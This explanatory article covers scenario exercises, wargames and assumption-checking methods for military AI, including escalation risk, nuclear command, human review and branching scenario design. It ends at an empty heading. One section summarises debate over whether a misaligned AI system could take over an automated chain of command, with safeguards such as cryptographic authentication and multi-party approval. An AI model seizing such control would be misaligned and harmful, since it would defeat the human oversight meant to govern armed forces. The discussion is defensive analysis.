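# Using scenario exercises to test strategic assumptions about military AI

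## Military AI and the exercises used to think about it

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, for tasks ranging from sorting satellite images to steering missiles. Governments buy it and plan around it based on beliefs about how people and machines will behave in a crisis. They may assume, for example, that a commander will notice when a computer is wrong, or that an adversary will not mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one. Nuclear-armed rivals have rarely come close enough to war to test these beliefs, so researchers and military staffs test them on imagined crises. They write scenarios, which describe a possible course of events without predicting it, and ask officers, officials and specialists to talk them through or play them out. These exercises primarily test reasoning, since they can show that a plan depends on an unchecked assumption. Some also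 produce evidence about how people behave under pressure, though specialists disagree about how far to trust it.

### The kinds of military AI

The systems called "military AI" have little in common. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that armed forces use or are developing, from autonomous fighter aircraft to a search tool for Pentagon policy documents, and argues that people should name the system they are debating.

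Decision support systems process data to help a person decide. Armed forces have used them since the 1970s, at first with hand-built decision trees and now with models that learn patterns from data. Many are used for intelligence analysis. Palantir, an American software company, sells MetaConstellation, which merges feeds from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media and alerts the user when the data meet a preset condition. The company Primer markets a much narrower tool that picks out Russian speech in intercepted audio, translates it and summarizes it in bullet points.

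A targeting aid is a decision-support system that proposes what to strike. Israel's Lavender system gives each person in a database a risk score, computed from phone records, social media connections and changes of address, and flags the people with the highest scores for possible attack. The appeal of such systems is speed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, report that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using a system named Maven, did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. That comparison doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct. Critics worry about the speed. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, repeats reports that Israeli officers spent as little as 20 seconds checking a Lavender target, but notes that the claim rests on six unnamed officers and remains largely unverified.

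Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human input at the time. Simple ones have existed for decades. The most limited modern form is a drone that can finish its attack alone after jamming cuts the link to its operator, a feature that Ukrainian firms now sell. At the other end, the German company Helsing's Centaur software has flown a Gripen fighter in mock air combat against a piloted one, with a human aboard to supervise. Reliability is the main concern with the limited kind. The maker of a South Korean anti-tank missile advertises training on more than 800,000 image frames, which Wood and colleagues equate to four to nine hours of film. The comparison is a little unfair, because well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive film frames, but it shows that a buyer can learn little from a large frame count.

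Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the systems a state uses to warn, direct and control its nuclear forces. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, cite some estimates that the American version has more than 200 separate systems. They expect AI to enter mainly through strategic warning, where it could combine sensor readings to filter out false alarms, and through decision support, where it could suggest courses of action within moments. A secondary use would be to re-rank targets as new intelligence arrives. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2025 that AI was "central" to modernising the network and that humans would keep the final say. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military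 AI Risks* (2026), integrating NC3 is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's plan for a joint command network, in which AI is central to interpreting incoming data.

A criticism that rules out one of these systems may not apply to another. Clearview AI, which has offered its face-recognition service to Ukraine, faces the criticism that such software misidentifies people because of how they look. Primer's audio tool doesn't process faces, and its likely failure is to flag a harmless local idiom as suspect. The fear that officers will hand moral decisions to a machine also applies more to some systems than to others. It is a serious concern for a targeting aid, which presents a name for someone to approve or refuse. Wood and colleagues think it is less serious for a missile that picks its target within limits an operator has already set, where the pressing question is whether the missile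 hits the right thing.

They also concede, in a footnote, that an analysis tool and a targeting aid can make exactly the same mistake, and that only the weight of the output differs. The same error can therefore occur in more than one category. A scenario needs to specify which AI system fails, because "the AI gets it wrong" could mean a missed heat signature, a mistranslated radio call or a badly ranked target list, and a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent the others. US warning practice, for example, requires two independent sensor systems to detect a threat before an alert goes out. That rule protects against a faulty satellite, but much less against a faulty model that merges the satellite's data with the radar's.

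### Escalation and strategic stability

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025) divides it into the usual three kinds. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, inadvertent when a state crosses a rival's threshold without expecting to, and accidental when it follows from a mistake or an unauthorised act. A commander who believed a false report about a Chinese ship and fired could cause accidental escalation.

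Much of the risk of inadvertent escalation comes from entanglement, the sharing of equipment between conventional and nuclear forces. The United States, for example, uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. If an adversary uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on such a satellite, hoping only to gain an edge in a conventional fight, the state that owns it may respond as though someone were disabling its nuclear deterrent. Because AI can create this risk without being used in nuclear weapons, SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concentrates on non-nuclear uses.

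Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. It depends largely on each state's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to strike back. AI that helps to find mobile missile launchers or submarines weakens that confidence, and a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to use them early. SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to stay survivable in the near term but thinks smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. The risk from AI also depends on a state's nuclear posture. Russia and the United States keep some forces ready to launch within minutes of a warning, so a decision aid that hurries their leaders is more dangerous than the same aid in a state that stores its warheads apart from its launchers.

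Officials usually answer such fears by pointing to human control. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", the American admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026. States broadly agree with him about nuclear weapons, but according to SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, they do not agree on what human control means or how to put it into practice. A person can make the final decision without exercising any judgement, either because there is too little time or because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without scrutiny.

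### Why direct evidence is scarce

There are very few past crises to study for answers to these questions. The best-known case is from 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to report a warning of nuclear attack that turned out to be false. It involves one officer and a warning system that predates modern machine learning by decades. Writers on AI constantly cite it as proof of the value of human judgement, but it can't be used to estimate how often other officers in his position would have reported the alarm. The wars in Gaza and Ukraine provide real examples of AI in targeting and in drones, but neither is a confrontation between two nuclear-armed states.

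Secrecy also limits the public record. Significant portions of NC3 are classified, and Saltini and colleagues explain that they inferred the functions of several subsystems from open sources. For example, BAE Systems does not mention AI in its description of a naval data link it is developing, but Saltini and colleagues conclude from the technical specifications and official statements that the next version will probably include AI. They may well be right, but the format can lead readers to mistake this inference for an observation. Wood and colleagues likewise admit to "educated guesswork" about the more secret systems they cover.

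AI also changes so quickly that even good evidence goes stale between one case and the next. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, that ChatGPT did not exist four years before they wrote. A study of how officers used a decision aid in 2021 describes a system that is now outdated. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general they interviewed, described decision-makers as torn between hearing that AI will end the human race and hearing that it "can't add 4 digit numbers".

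Political scientists have faced this problem before in studying nuclear war. *Wargaming for International Relations Research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) recommends wargames for such cases, where events are rare or evidence is hard to observe.

### Scenario, tabletop exercise, wargame, forecast

People often use these words loosely, and the differences affect what a result can support.

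Pruet and colleagues describe a scenario in which, by 2030, AI has made undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster than before. By 2040, navies have therefore gained a century's worth of progress, before the last of the twelve Columbia-class missile submarines that the United States plans has made its first deployment. Those submarines deter an attack only because they are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues make no prediction about timing, and the scenario does not need to be likely to be useful, because planners can use it to test whether a plan would still work if submarines could no longer hide. It gives little attention to some large conditions, such as the step from a laboratory discovery to a working network of sensors in the ocean.

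A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants say how they would respond to a scenario. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, written for American emergency planners, sets out a basic form in which the scenario stays constant during the discussion. The method is used for nuclear weapons as well as floods. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), the institute held a workshop in Washington on 10 April 2025 on how new AI in these systems could alter deterrence over the following five years. Rautenbach describes the institute's work on the subject as a structured tabletop exercise.

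In a wargame, players make decisions for opposing sides, and those decisions change what happens next. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* defines a wargame as a safe setting in which "people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". Determining those consequences is called adjudication. A panel of experts can do it by judgement, the players can agree among themselves, or the organisers can use fixed rules or a computer model. Rautenbach sketches a wargame about military AI in which the organisers run a nuclear crisis many times, give only some players an AI decision aid, and compare how far players escalate with and without it.

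The handbook requires human players. Under that rule, the nuclear crises that language models played against one another in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) are computer simulations, even though they resemble games. The distinction between games and tabletop exercises is less clear. In the State of Tennessee's *Exercise Types*, another guide for emergency planners, players' decisions affect how the story unfolds even in a tabletop exercise. It is therefore safer to classify an exercise by whether an opponent was free to respond and who decided what happened next than by its name.

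A forecast gives a probability to a defined event by a set date, so that someone can later score it. The prediction about the naval data link comes close but lacks a probability and a deadline. "There is a 70 per cent chance that BAE Systems will publicly confirm AI-based sensor fusion in the link by the end of 2028" would qualify (the figures are invented). Nobody can score the submarine story because it has no stated probability.

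### Where the method came from

Mitchell's *Scenario Planning for the Twenty-first-Century Military Strategist* traces scenario planning to group decision-making methods that emerged after the Second World War. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, refined these methods. RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force, also ran political-military wargames in the 1950s. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, cites John Emery's 2021 history of these wargames.

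According to Mitchell, scenario planning was so complicated that it almost died out, especially in the armed forces, until Pierre Wack, a strategist at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, reworked it for private industry in the 1970s. Businesses kept using it. Mitchell wants to return it to the military in a ten-hour version, because the full process takes from two weeks to several months and commanders do not have that much time. This history takes up only a few sentences at the start of a practical guide. It is adequate evidence that the method passed from Kahn to Wack, but weaker evidence of why the military lost interest.

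In 1983, an American wargame named Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that ruined the world. Rautenbach credits it with helping to turn US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. Yet NATO Allied Command Transformation warns that wargames are neither reproducible nor predictive, and that their insights must be checked with other methods. Rautenbach hopes to partly overcome these limits with simpler games, repeated dozens or even hundreds of times. However, players would still be facing an invented crisis, with no real one to compare it against.

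## What a strategic assumption is and when it has failed

A strategic assumption is a belief about how states, forces or machines will behave, on which a plan or policy depends. Many people believe that computers will soon outplay generals, but that belief becomes a strategic assumption only when, for example, a navy cuts its officer training because of it.

An assumption is different from a fact, a goal or a prediction, though they are easy to confuse. The two-sensor rule in American warning practice is a fact, which anyone with access can check today. Admiral Cooper's promise that humans will have the final say is a goal, which his government can keep or abandon. That goal depends on the assumption that the human who decides will notice when the machine is wrong. Like this assumption, a prediction is about the future, but no plan has to depend on it. Planners rarely attach a probability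 to an assumption and instead proceed as though it were true.

Assumptions are hardest to distinguish from facts. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), a RAND report for the US Army, defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies a plan. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the assertion is true. One of the report's examples is "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks." Analysts can only reach such a number by indirect measurement, so a planner who relies on it is relying on a judgement, even though it looks like a fact.

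Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies wrongly judged that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. A commission that examined the error found analysts "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions" (quoted in a RAND study of how analysts work). According to the same study, gaps in intelligence collection and unreliable sources also contributed.

A group can think of the right scenario and still dismiss it. Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which has the same title as the report, opens with American officers who met in 1940 to imagine events that could lead to war. One suggested a Japanese air attack on a navy base in Hawaii, and the others dismissed the idea out of hand. Dewar doesn't name the officers, and the story is neat enough to treat with some caution. It still shows why imagination alone is not enough, since the officers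 had no procedure requiring them to ask what they would have to believe to rule the attack out.

### Assumption-Based Planning

Dewar and his colleagues developed such a procedure, Assumption-Based Planning, around 1990, when the Army was trying to plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. Army planners had been extrapolating trends to predict a likely future, which works badly when trends change abruptly, as they did when the Soviet empire collapsed. Assumption-Based Planning instead starts from a finished plan and works back to the beliefs it depends on.

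The first step is to find the assumptions by reading the plan and questioning the people who wrote it. Dewar and colleagues advise looking for sentences that record a choice, such as "We will stress offensive operations," because a reader can ask what would have to be true for that choice to be right. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is little help, since no army would choose the opposite. They tried this on a draft Army concept from September 1990 and agreed with its drafters on 23 assumptions, eight of which the drafters had left unstated. In the sample that the report prints, only the unstated ones were arguably important.

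Next, planners sort the list by two tests. The first is whether an assumption is load-bearing, meaning that its failure would force a change in the plan. An assumption can be important without being load-bearing. The Army had spent heavily on preparing to fight alongside allies, but its operations would stay the same if it had to fight alone, so the assumption that it would have allies was not load-bearing. The assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing, because the Army would have to change its plan if they failed.

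An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail within the period the plan covers. Without a time limit, every assumption is vulnerable. The assumption that missile submarines will stay hidden is load-bearing for American deterrence whatever the period. It looks safe over two years but is vulnerable over fifteen, because the tenfold acceleration in undersea sensing that Pruet and colleagues imagine is at least plausible in that time.

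For each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable, planners then choose indicators (which Dewar calls "signposts"), actions to protect it, and hedges. Dewar's example is a dinner date on a restaurant patio. A forecast of rain is an indicator that the assumption of good weather is failing. Getting an unreliable car repaired beforehand is a protective or "shaping" action, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedge, because it helps only if the breakdown happens anyway. For the submarines, an indicator might be a rival navy following one for several days. Quieter propulsion would be a shaping action, and a larger share of warheads on bombers would be a hedge.

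Hedging is the most demanding step, since planners must rethink the plan as though the assumption had already failed. The method produces scenarios at this step, because Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing and exploring a plausible world in which the assumption has failed. Since these scenarios are built from a failed assumption, they are relevant to the plan from the start. Dewar thinks this gives them an advantage over the polished ones that organisations buy from consultants, which are often hard to connect to any decision the organisation faces.

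The evidence that the method works is thin, as its inventors admit. Dewar concedes that surprises that did not happen can't easily be counted, and offers cases instead. In late 2000 his team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans assumed continued economic growth. The planner seemed taken aback and agreed to consider a downturn, but one began before the company had finished doing so. By Dewar's account, the team found in 1987 that proposed Army doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that America led in long-range weapons, and the Army changed the text. Yet the 1990 draft had a very similar unstated assumption, that America had at least parity in such weapons. Either the lesson did not last or the two accounts describe the same episode with different dates.

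The 1993 report says no short-term result can "prove" a planning method, and it proposes judging a method by whether planners find it useful. That is a low bar, because people also find reassuring methods useful.

### The Key Assumptions Check

Intelligence analysts have their own version, the Key Assumptions Check, which Artner, Girven and Bruce describe in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* as a systematic effort to state and question the assumptions behind an analyst's reading of the evidence. It is one of the structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures that American agencies adopted more widely after the Iraq failure. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* presents these techniques as help with the "mind-set" problem, which includes both the limits of the human mind and incomplete information. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions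 Check* describes a version from a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson, in which a group that includes outsiders lists the assumptions on a whiteboard, criticises them, and sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

Analysts who run that check ask how good the evidence for an assumption is now, while Dewar's planners ask what would happen if it failed and whether it could fail soon enough to affect the plan. Analysts would class the assumption that submarines will stay hidden as "supported" and might give it no further attention, although the plan depends on it and AI could expose the submarines. An unsupported assumption may be harmless if no part of the plan depends on it. A planner could sensibly use both methods.

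It is unclear whether such techniques improve judgement. Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014 and found no agency that routinely measured the techniques' effect. They also found little or no evidence that any particular technique corrects the error it is meant to correct. In their pilot review of intelligence publications, however, the minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes. But the sample was small, and analysts may have used the techniques mainly on papers that needed a broad range anyway.

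Most of the experiments concern a related technique, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. The analyst draws up a table of hypotheses and evidence, then favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reviews a trial with 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom were trained in the technique. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the others, and their reasoning was less consistent. The comparison is less clear-cut than it sounds, because 80 per cent of the untrained group arranged the evidence in a similar table without being told to.

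Dhami and colleagues then tested whether the table itself reduced confirmation bias among 161 students and staff at a British university. In this test, confirmation bias meant relying only on evidence that supports a hypothesis. The standard layout, with hypotheses in columns, did not reduce the bias, but putting the hypotheses in rows did. In a separate study, most of 62 Dutch military analysts did not show the bias, so there may have been little to reduce.

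Scenarios have done no better at making predictions accurate. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which developing scenarios made people's predictions worse. Defenders reply that agencies use scenarios to lay out possible futures, not to predict. That is fair, but it means defenders cannot claim accuracy as a benefit. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) argues for bringing structured techniques and forecasting methods closer together.

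Listing assumptions is still useful for a more modest reason, which is that other people can argue with a list. Dewar suggests presenting it with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of", which tempts a newcomer to add something obvious that the planners missed. He reports that some of the most critical hidden assumptions come to light this way.

### How a vague assumption escapes every test

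A list of assumptions helps only if the assumptions could turn out to be false. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), President Trump's national-security memorandum of 5 June 2026 orders the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while making it reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable. That order sets a goal, but a planner might turn one of its words into an assumption, such as "Our attack drones will remain controllable."

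If a drone loses its radio link and destroys an ambulance, the planner can still call it controllable because an operator had set its search area. If the link had held but the operator had reacted too slowly, the planner could point to the working abort button. If the button had failed, the planner could blame maintenance rather than the design. Because the planner can explain away any accident in this way, no exercise can test the assumption that the drone is controllable.

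The assumption can fail if it is stated as "When an operator orders an abort, at least 99 drones in 100 break off within two seconds, including under jamming." A week on a test range could show this claim to be false. The figures are invented, and an army might reasonably choose others.

### Review, speed, signals and deterrence

The belief that **human review stops errors** also needs to be stated in a form that can be tested. For example, an officer who checks an AI system's report before anyone uses force will reject most false reports in the minutes a crisis allows. Supporters of this belief point to Petrov. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that elected leaders who proposed to trust AI with nuclear war would soon lose power, and that authoritarian leaders dislike handing big decisions to anyone. This is a good reason to expect that a human will stay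 involved in the decision, but it doesn't show whether that human will notice an error.

Workload is a large part of the objection. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Petrov had one alarm and time to doubt it, whereas an officer who must approve a thousand targets in a day is rubber-stamping. NTI (2025), a nuclear-security organisation, interviewed 32 experts and also reports a concern that a "human in the loop" may be necessary but insufficient, because the information may be bad before it reaches the reviewer. The assumption would be seriously in doubt if reviewers approved planted false reports about as often as true ones. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, thinks a false report about a Chinese ship has already exposed its limits.

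Much of the spending on military AI is based on the belief that **faster decisions give an advantage**. More precisely, the assumption is that a force that uses AI to decide faster than its opponent will achieve more of its war aims than it would have without AI. DefenseScoop's *Army Futures Command’s Gen. Rainey reflects on AI’s potential in modern warfare* reports that General Rainey, then head of US Army Futures Command, hoped AI would let commanders make more, better and faster decisions. *Humanity’s Last Order* (Lacey, 2026) goes further and argues that advanced AI could make war move faster than people can think. If it does, a side that waits for its people to think will always act late.

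Speed is most valuable where mistakes are hardest to catch. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that autonomy improves data processing, command speed and operations without communications. But it argues that in these same conditions current models are most dangerous, operators defer to them most, and no human is in place to stop a failure. The Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026), from West Point, also warns, "Speed absent judgment creates strategic risk".

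If a fast force failed to reach its aims, that would count against the assumption, and the 2026 war with Iran may be an example. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model through the Maven system in that war. Arquilla (2026) judges in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that AI-aided air power failed there, but he also thinks strategic air power had failed before, without AI. If bombing was the wrong tool, its failure is weak evidence about the value of choosing targets quickly.

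People less often discuss the assumption that **opponents read automated actions correctly**. Under this assumption, when a machine does something its government did not order, the rival's leaders will recognise this before they retaliate. The best reason to believe it is that both governments want to avoid an accidental war, so one has a motive to explain quickly and the other to listen. But a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation. Planners are also prone to what Artner and colleagues call mirror imaging, which is assuming that foreign leaders would behave as one's own would. If players in a wargame regularly treated an opponent's malfunction as a deliberate attack, and kept doing so after the opponent denied it, that would be evidence against the assumption.

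Finally, many strategists believe that **nuclear deterrence caps lower-level conflict**: two nuclear-armed states may fight with conventional or cyber weapons, but fear of retaliation will keep them from attacks that threaten either one's survival. Rainey took this logic for granted when he remarked that nobody wins a war between two nuclear superpowers. The logic is strong, but AI that finds submarines would weaken it by putting retaliation in doubt. AI may also lead to more small wars between nuclear powers, each of which could escalate. Officials told Pruet and colleagues they feared that AI would make war politically easier and make fighting seem "riskless".

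A nuclear attack that grew out of a conventional fight would clearly contradict this assumption, but that evidence would come far too late to be useful. An earlier sign would be a state knowingly attacking a rival's nuclear command network with conventional or cyber weapons. The scholar James Johnson has used fictional crises to explore how the assumption might fail.

### Could one fault turn a large force?

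Today, no single mistake, hack or illegal order can turn a decisive share of a modern military to a catastrophic purpose. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, published by the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) accepts this but argues that automation could change it.

His reasoning starts with how orders pass down the chain of command. When commanders decide to take an island, officers at each level break that order into smaller ones for the level below. Almost everyone obeys, but each person can question an order that does not fit what the unit sees, delay a reckless one, or refuse a plainly illegal one, so a corrupted order has to get past many people. Autonomous systems remove those people, starting at the lowest ranks. Under the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones in place of human wingmen.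 The next step is a lead drone that receives an objective, such as suppressing air defences in one sector, and divides the work among a swarm by itself.

If armed forces repeat this at every level, one person ends up commanding a force that carries out any order it receives. A foreign hacker, an officer planning a coup, or a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) would need to take over only that one point of command. The risk grows well before command narrows to one person, because it depends on how few points of command control a decisive share of the force.

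Torges borrows his remedies from nuclear command. Militaries can authenticate orders cryptographically, limit how much of the force can be commanded from any one point, and require more than one party to agree before the force acts. He expects commanders to welcome the first two because they protect commanders' control, but to resist the third because it restricts that control.

Ten days later, in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, the former US Army aviation officer Steckler (2026) gave a very different assessment, doubting that an AI system could seize a military at all. The system would have to want to and be able to defeat or deter armed forces, and humans would have to be careless enough to let it. Most American equipment needs a crew, sits under physical guard and has no internet connection. As a company commander, Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters,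 drones, vehicles and small arms. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with control of the internet and the power grid.

He also thinks the military changes too slowly to hand over control by surprise. Some Army cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Pentagon used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. His longer paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), describes eight bottlenecks, including bureaucracy, industrial capacity and testing. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues, comparing AI to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut.

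Steckler grants that any single obstacle could be overcome, but the argument depends on how many must be overcome together. Five independent conditions, each with an even chance, would all come true about 3 per cent of the time. But the conditions may not be independent, because an arms race in drones could make several of them likely at once. Torges describes this kind of pressure, arguing that a rival's automation can force a military to automate too.

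Much of the disagreement is about timing. Torges describes what follows if armed forces automate their chains of command, while Steckler argues that they will not do so soon or completely. In Dewar's terms, the assumption is load-bearing for both, but they differ on when it becomes vulnerable. Steckler's evidence is persuasive for a plan that runs to 2030, but much less so for one that runs to 2050.

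It is also relevant mainly to an AI system taking over by itself. An officer could use AI in a coup even if the AI had no goals of its own, and a fault can do damage without taking over any equipment. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which commanders who rely on shared models lose the variety of thinking that would let them see what the models miss. One bad update to a shared decision aid could mislead hundreds of officers at once, even if every tank they commanded remained crewed, guarded and offline.

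The assumption would fail if testers playing the attacker showed that one stolen account or one altered software update could misdirect most of a force before anyone lower down had a real chance to refuse. As an earlier indicator, armed forces could track the share of their weapons that can fire without anyone below the top command agreeing.

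## How a branching scenario is built

A branching scenario follows one crisis from a fixed starting point and splits at branch points, where events can go more than one way depending on a stated condition. It makes concrete the question of whether an opponent would recognise a machine's error, which arguing in general terms rarely settles.

Suppose an armed patrol drone belonging to State B destroys a border post in State A. State B's government truthfully says the drone malfunctioned, but State A cannot know that this is true.

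### From the question to the indicators

The designer begins with a question that the endings can answer. "Could a faulty drone start a war that neither government wants?" works because each branch ends either with such a war or without one. "How will AI change border security?" is too broad, because no single course of events would settle it. The designer also uses the question to decide what to leave out, such as the price of the drone.

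The designer then sets the starting state, which covers where the forces are, what has just happened and what each government knows. The designer should record facts and beliefs separately. The malfunction is a fact in this scenario, but State A's leaders will act on what they believe about it.

The designer then lists the actors with their aims and fears. For example, State A wants to deter further attacks and fears looking weak. State B wants to keep patrolling a disputed strip of land and fears losing it. A mediator, perhaps a regional organisation, wants the shooting to stop. Without such a list, the designer has little reason to choose one event over another, except that it makes a better story.

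Most of the branch points come from the choices these actors face. State A can retaliate or show restraint, and State B can then escalate or withdraw. Other branch points can come from chance, such as whether State A's investigators recover a readable flight log from the wreck.

One objection to branching scenarios is that the designer chooses the branches, so someone who expects a war can draw a tree in which most of them lead to one. Speaking to the Boston broadcaster WGBH, a participant in early American crisis games recalled expecting it to be easy to invent situations that escalated to the brink of nuclear war. The organisers set up the first of these games to study the headquarters of the American nuclear bomber force, where they thought the important events would soon take place. After many games, nothing much had happened there. The live players in those games could decline to escalate,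 but a designer who writes a tree alone has nobody to reject the expected branch.

A branch marked "anything else" only partly makes up for the branches a scenario leaves out. Psychologists have studied how people read fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to show the ways a system can fail. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) reports that when someone removes branches from such a tree, people do not transfer all of the missing probability to the "all other" branch. A war planner who reads a tree without a cyberattack branch will probably underestimate the chance of a cyberattack, even if the tree has an "anything else" branch.

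Each branch also needs a condition precise enough for an observer to tell whether events have met it. "State A retaliates if tensions rise" fails this test, because tensions have already risen. "State A retaliates if its cabinet concludes within 48 hours that the attack was deliberate" is better. This version also reveals the assumption that the cabinet would hold back if it believed the attack was a malfunction. The designer records that assumption in an assumption register, which lists each assumption's source, the strength of its evidence and what would disprove it.

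A branch can stop once the designer's question has an answer. The end state should include whatever the actors care about, such as how many people died, who holds the strip and whether State B still flies its drones.

Finally, the designer picks indicators that would show which branch a real crisis was entering. A useful indicator is much more likely on one branch than on the other. State A would condemn the attack publicly whether or not it meant to retaliate, so an observer would learn very little from a condemnation. The observer would learn more if State A evacuated the villages within range of State B's artillery.

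### Storylines and grids

A single storyline, such as the submarine story by Pruet and colleagues, is easier to write than a branching scenario. But a reader can't tell which step mattered most, because the story never shows what would have happened if a step had gone differently.

A two-by-two grid crosses two uncertainties to make four alternative worlds. A designer might ask whether drone software is reliable and whether the two governments have a working hotline, then describe each of the four combinations. An exercise on AI in nuclear command has also used four worlds. The format suits long-term planning, since a defence ministry can check whether its budget makes sense in all four worlds. Unlike a tree, however, a grid doesn't show the order of events. That order matters in the border crisis because the hotline is useful only after the drone has fired and before State A's cabinet has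 decided what to do.

### Scenario Bundle Analysis

The political scientist Amos Perlmutter and the game theorist Reinhard Selten turned these steps into a formal method, Scenario Bundle Analysis, at a conference on the Persian Gulf in Bad Salzuflen, West Germany, in October 1976. Nakamura and Okada (中村 and 岡田, 1978) give an early account in a Japanese article, *国際関係の結果予測の展開形ゲーム* (roughly, "An extensive-form game for predicting outcomes in international relations").

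Eleven specialists in politics, economics and military affairs considered 22 actors, ranging from Kuwait to the Soviet Union and the Palestine Liberation Organization, and ranked each one's aims and fears by importance. An aim had to be concrete enough for someone to judge afterwards whether the actor had moved closer to it. The specialists graded the likelihood of domestic events, such as a revolution or a ruler's death, in words rather than numbers, from very unlikely to "at least a reasonable probability".

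One of the specialists' trees starts when Saudi Arabia makes a stronger position in the Gulf a leading aim. It may then take over the Emirates. Iran can intervene, or it can sign a defence treaty with Saudi Arabia and accept the takeover. If Iran intervenes, the United States can mediate or stay out. The specialists solved the tree by working backwards from the end. They judged that the United States would mediate, and that Iran, expecting this, would rather intervene than do nothing. But they thought both Iran and Saudi Arabia would prefer the treaty, so the solution was that Iran would accept the takeover.

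Nakamura and Okada see an advantage in looking back to find which tree resembled events and why the others did not. This works only for a tree whose starting event occurs. Saudi Arabia never took over the Emirates, so no one has been able to check this tree against real events.

A second objection is that trees grow too fast to finish. With two choices at each of ten steps, a tree has 1,024 endings, and with three choices it has 59,049. The Gulf specialists identified 46 opening actions and 13 domestic events, any of which could start a tree, but built only the 14 trees they considered plausible. They also kept each tree small by ending a branch when no actor wanted to respond and dropping an option if another was better for the actor whatever happened next.

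*Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) rebuilds the method so that software can run it. The software generates the tree from a separate database, which holds the actors and their coalitions; their attributes (such as military strength), attitudes and relations; the options open to them; and the events that could happen to them. Attitudes now include beliefs as well as aims and fears, so an analyst can record that State A wrongly thinks the attack was deliberate. An option enters the tree only if the actor has the means and the authority to take it. When new evidence changes the database, the software regenerates the trees.

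They also let chance events occur partway through a tree, while the 1976 version allowed them only at the start. This matters for military AI because a system can fail in the middle of a crisis as well as at the beginning.

To limit the growth of trees, Pitz and Ferraz score options by how much they matter and leave out those below a threshold. In one example, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.5 admits an online protest campaign that scores 1.8, so whether the campaign appears in the tree depends on the analyst's choice of threshold. They recommend varying such choices and reporting which conclusions still hold. This is good practice and partly answers the objection about the designer's power, though it can only restore options that someone has already listed. Pitz and Ferraz concede that pruning may miss unlikely events with severe consequences. This is a serious weakness for studying nuclear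 escalation, because those events are the main reason to run the exercise.

### Solving the border incident

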